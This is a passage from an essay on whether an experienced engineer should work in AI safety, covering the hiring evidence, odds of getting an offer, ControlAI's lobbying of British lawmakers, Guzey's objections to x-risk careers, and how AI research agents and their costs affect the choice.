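None of this evidence is very strong. A job advertisement shows what an employer wants but not how long the post stays empty, and employers benefit from having plenty of applicants even for jobs they could easily fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which gathered everything its author could find in late April 2026, concluded that the field probably needs more leaders but warned that many of the sources were outdated or unreliable. Still, employers have no obvious motive to ask for managers if they lack junior researchers instead.

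Mara is new to AI research but is an experienced engineer. BlueDot's examples of useful experience include making good decisions about designing complex databases, which is close to what she already does. She would be one of thousands of applicants to MATS, but might be one of only a handful of people offering to run a safety organisation's systems. So she could reasonably decide not to retrain as a researcher, but she would still have no good excuse for ignoring the other posts.

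She may also rule herself out too soon. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls operations and management posts neglected and says readers don't have to be a perfect fit, especially when organisations are struggling to hire. Such advice can go out of date quickly, because the newsletter that carried it has more than 500,000 subscribers. If one in a hundred applied for a role, that would be 5,000 people, over three times the size of the field.

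Applying is the cheapest way to find out. Suppose Mara applies for ten suitable posts and has a 10% chance of getting each. If the chances are independent, she will get at least one offer with a probability of

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65%.

Her real chance is lower, because a weakness that puts off one employer will probably put off others. If all ten turn her down and several say she lacks the same thing, she has learned something she couldn't have learned by reflecting on her own abilities. She can then leave direct work to others with a fairly clear conscience, at least until she acquires what she lacks. The rejections don't excuse her from giving money, since she can do that without being hired.

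### Telling lawmakers and the public

Mara doesn't need to be hired before she speaks to her representative, either. Gabriel Alfour designed the strategy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for laws against the development of superintelligence. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) argues that people who fear extinction from AI have spent a decade finding clever alternatives to saying so. He thinks political work means getting lawmakers' attention, informing them, persuading them and giving them something to do. He says persuasion is the easiest step, because people already want to stay alive. Most of the lawmakers he deals with had never heard of the danger.

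In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Many policy experts had told the group that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction. Alfour credits the campaign with two debates on related subjects that the House of Lords held in January 2026.

A critic in the comments was unimpressed because, by his count, only 35 of the 112 supporters sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and 33 MPs had just signed a motion about chatbots that imitate friendship. He looked up five of ControlAI's supporters and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader thought that information might be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they would need to be firmly persuaded to back a law that costs companies a lot of money.

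Alfour replied that he was claiming only that the experts had been wrong about what lawmakers would listen to. He seems to have shown that. It is still unclear whether listening leads to legislation, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest.

Someone else in the discussion asked how much effort each signature took. ControlAI had about ten staff in 2025, according to McAleese's list, or 11 supporters per staff member, including three or four MPs. Ten times the staff would probably not win ten times as many MPs, since the first to sign are usually the easiest to convince. But few people are doing this work. Only about 80 of the roughly 500 non-technical workers on the list belong to groups that McAleese classed as advocacy.

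Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the related complaint that a technical community warned about AI risk before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. If so, Mara may be useful partly because she is an ordinary engineer with no career in the field to protect.

Alfour also says many people would think it dishonest to believe in extinction risk, work for an AI policy organisation and not make that belief abundantly clear. This duty of honesty applies to people whatever their comparative advantage is. It probably doesn't require a specialist in deepfakes to announce her estimate of extinction risk at every meeting. But someone who thinks extinction is the greatest danger of AI misleads her readers if she leaves it out of a report on the main dangers.

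One reader found the arguments about the danger solid but was unenthusiastic about the remedy. He feared that stopping advanced AI would require controls on computers and private life that he would hate to live under. If Mara shares this fear, it would be a good reason to oppose particular laws, and she could tell her representative in one letter that she worries about both AI and the controls.

### The case against making it a career

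In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, Alexey Guzey objects to careers in preventing extinction. He argues that people whose jobs depend on a danger will struggle to admit when it has gone away. He also regrets losing the cures and art that such talented people might have produced. He thinks paying attention to something strengthens it, and cites Sam Altman's remark that Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone to speed up advanced AI by making people aware of it.

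The incentive Guzey describes is real, and it is a reason to be wary of safety professionals' estimates of the risk. But it doesn't make the risk smaller, and people paid to build AI have the opposite incentive and usually much higher salaries. The incentive also hardly affects volunteers or donors, who lose nothing if the danger is imaginary.

The loss to the rest of science is modest so far. The world has about nine million researchers, so 1,400 people are roughly one in 6,000 of them, though Guzey could say that they include a disproportionate number of the brightest. A gifted cancer researcher might well do more good by staying in her field, but few people would say the same of an engineer who works on an online casino's payments.

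Guzey makes an exception for an asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years. He would admire people who worked on that, because it is a concrete problem that they would solve and then move on from. This is a large concession, because it means he objects mainly to vague dangers and permanent careers. Mara could follow his advice by treating the work as a project. She might spend two years on a safety organisation's systems while keeping up the skills that other employers want. She would then be freer to conclude that the risk was exaggerated, because she could find work elsewhere.

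She may also care more about something else. Even the people who argued in 2022 that almost anyone could be useful in AI were addressing those who put doing good first, and they accepted that others might stay out for personal reasons. They only asked those people not to convince themselves that the work they preferred was also the most useful.

Some people who leave a safety job keep working on AI risk elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy in 2025 for Anthropic, where he hoped his work would be more useful. Paul Christiano, who wrote the notes on when to earn and give, worked at OpenAI, founded a research centre and now leads safety work at a US government agency. Both men still work on the problem, though critics may think either chose badly. A resignation is weak evidence about the risk until the person explains why they left and what they will do next.

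AI companies can restrict what their safety staff publish, which may lead some to leave. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This is one anonymous account, but Mara should ask what she could publish before she accepts such a post.

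### How research agents change the calculation

AI systems now do part of the work that a new researcher would have done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

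AI agents that run experiments can make a human researcher's work more or less valuable, depending on what she contributes. Suppose she spends 10 hours a week choosing questions and checking results, and 30 hours running experiments. If agents take over half of the experimental work, she can do 40 hours' work in 25, so she produces 1.6 times as much. If they take over all of it, she produces four times as much. But someone who can only run experiments that other people have designed would then add very little, because the agents would have run them anyway.

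Junior research posts are the most exposed to replacement by AI. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has since surpassed, over a human research intern. This strengthens the case for leaving entry-level research to others. But senior researchers start out as juniors, and it isn't clear where the next ones will learn to supervise people.

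Checking may take more of a researcher's time than the example assumes. In October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results produced by an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematics is unusually easy to check. In safety research, people often disagree about what would count as success, so agents that do well on clearly defined tasks may do less well there.

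Nobody knows how long human judgement will stay scarce. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement, and when asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

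Agents also cost money, which affects the choice between working and giving. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, a MATS fellow's monthly computing budget of $8,000 would last just over three days, and Mara's $30,000 would last twelve and a half. Independent safety groups may therefore be short of computing as well as managers, and a donor can now pay for some research that doesn't require hiring anyone.

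The pace of AI progress is another reason for Mara not to retrain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had not run a controlled experiment. If the whole field is moving at that pace, it would make nearly four years of progress at the old rate during her two years of retraining, and the research post she was preparing for might no longer exist. She is more likely to be useful with the skills she already has, which she could offer to a safety organisation this month.
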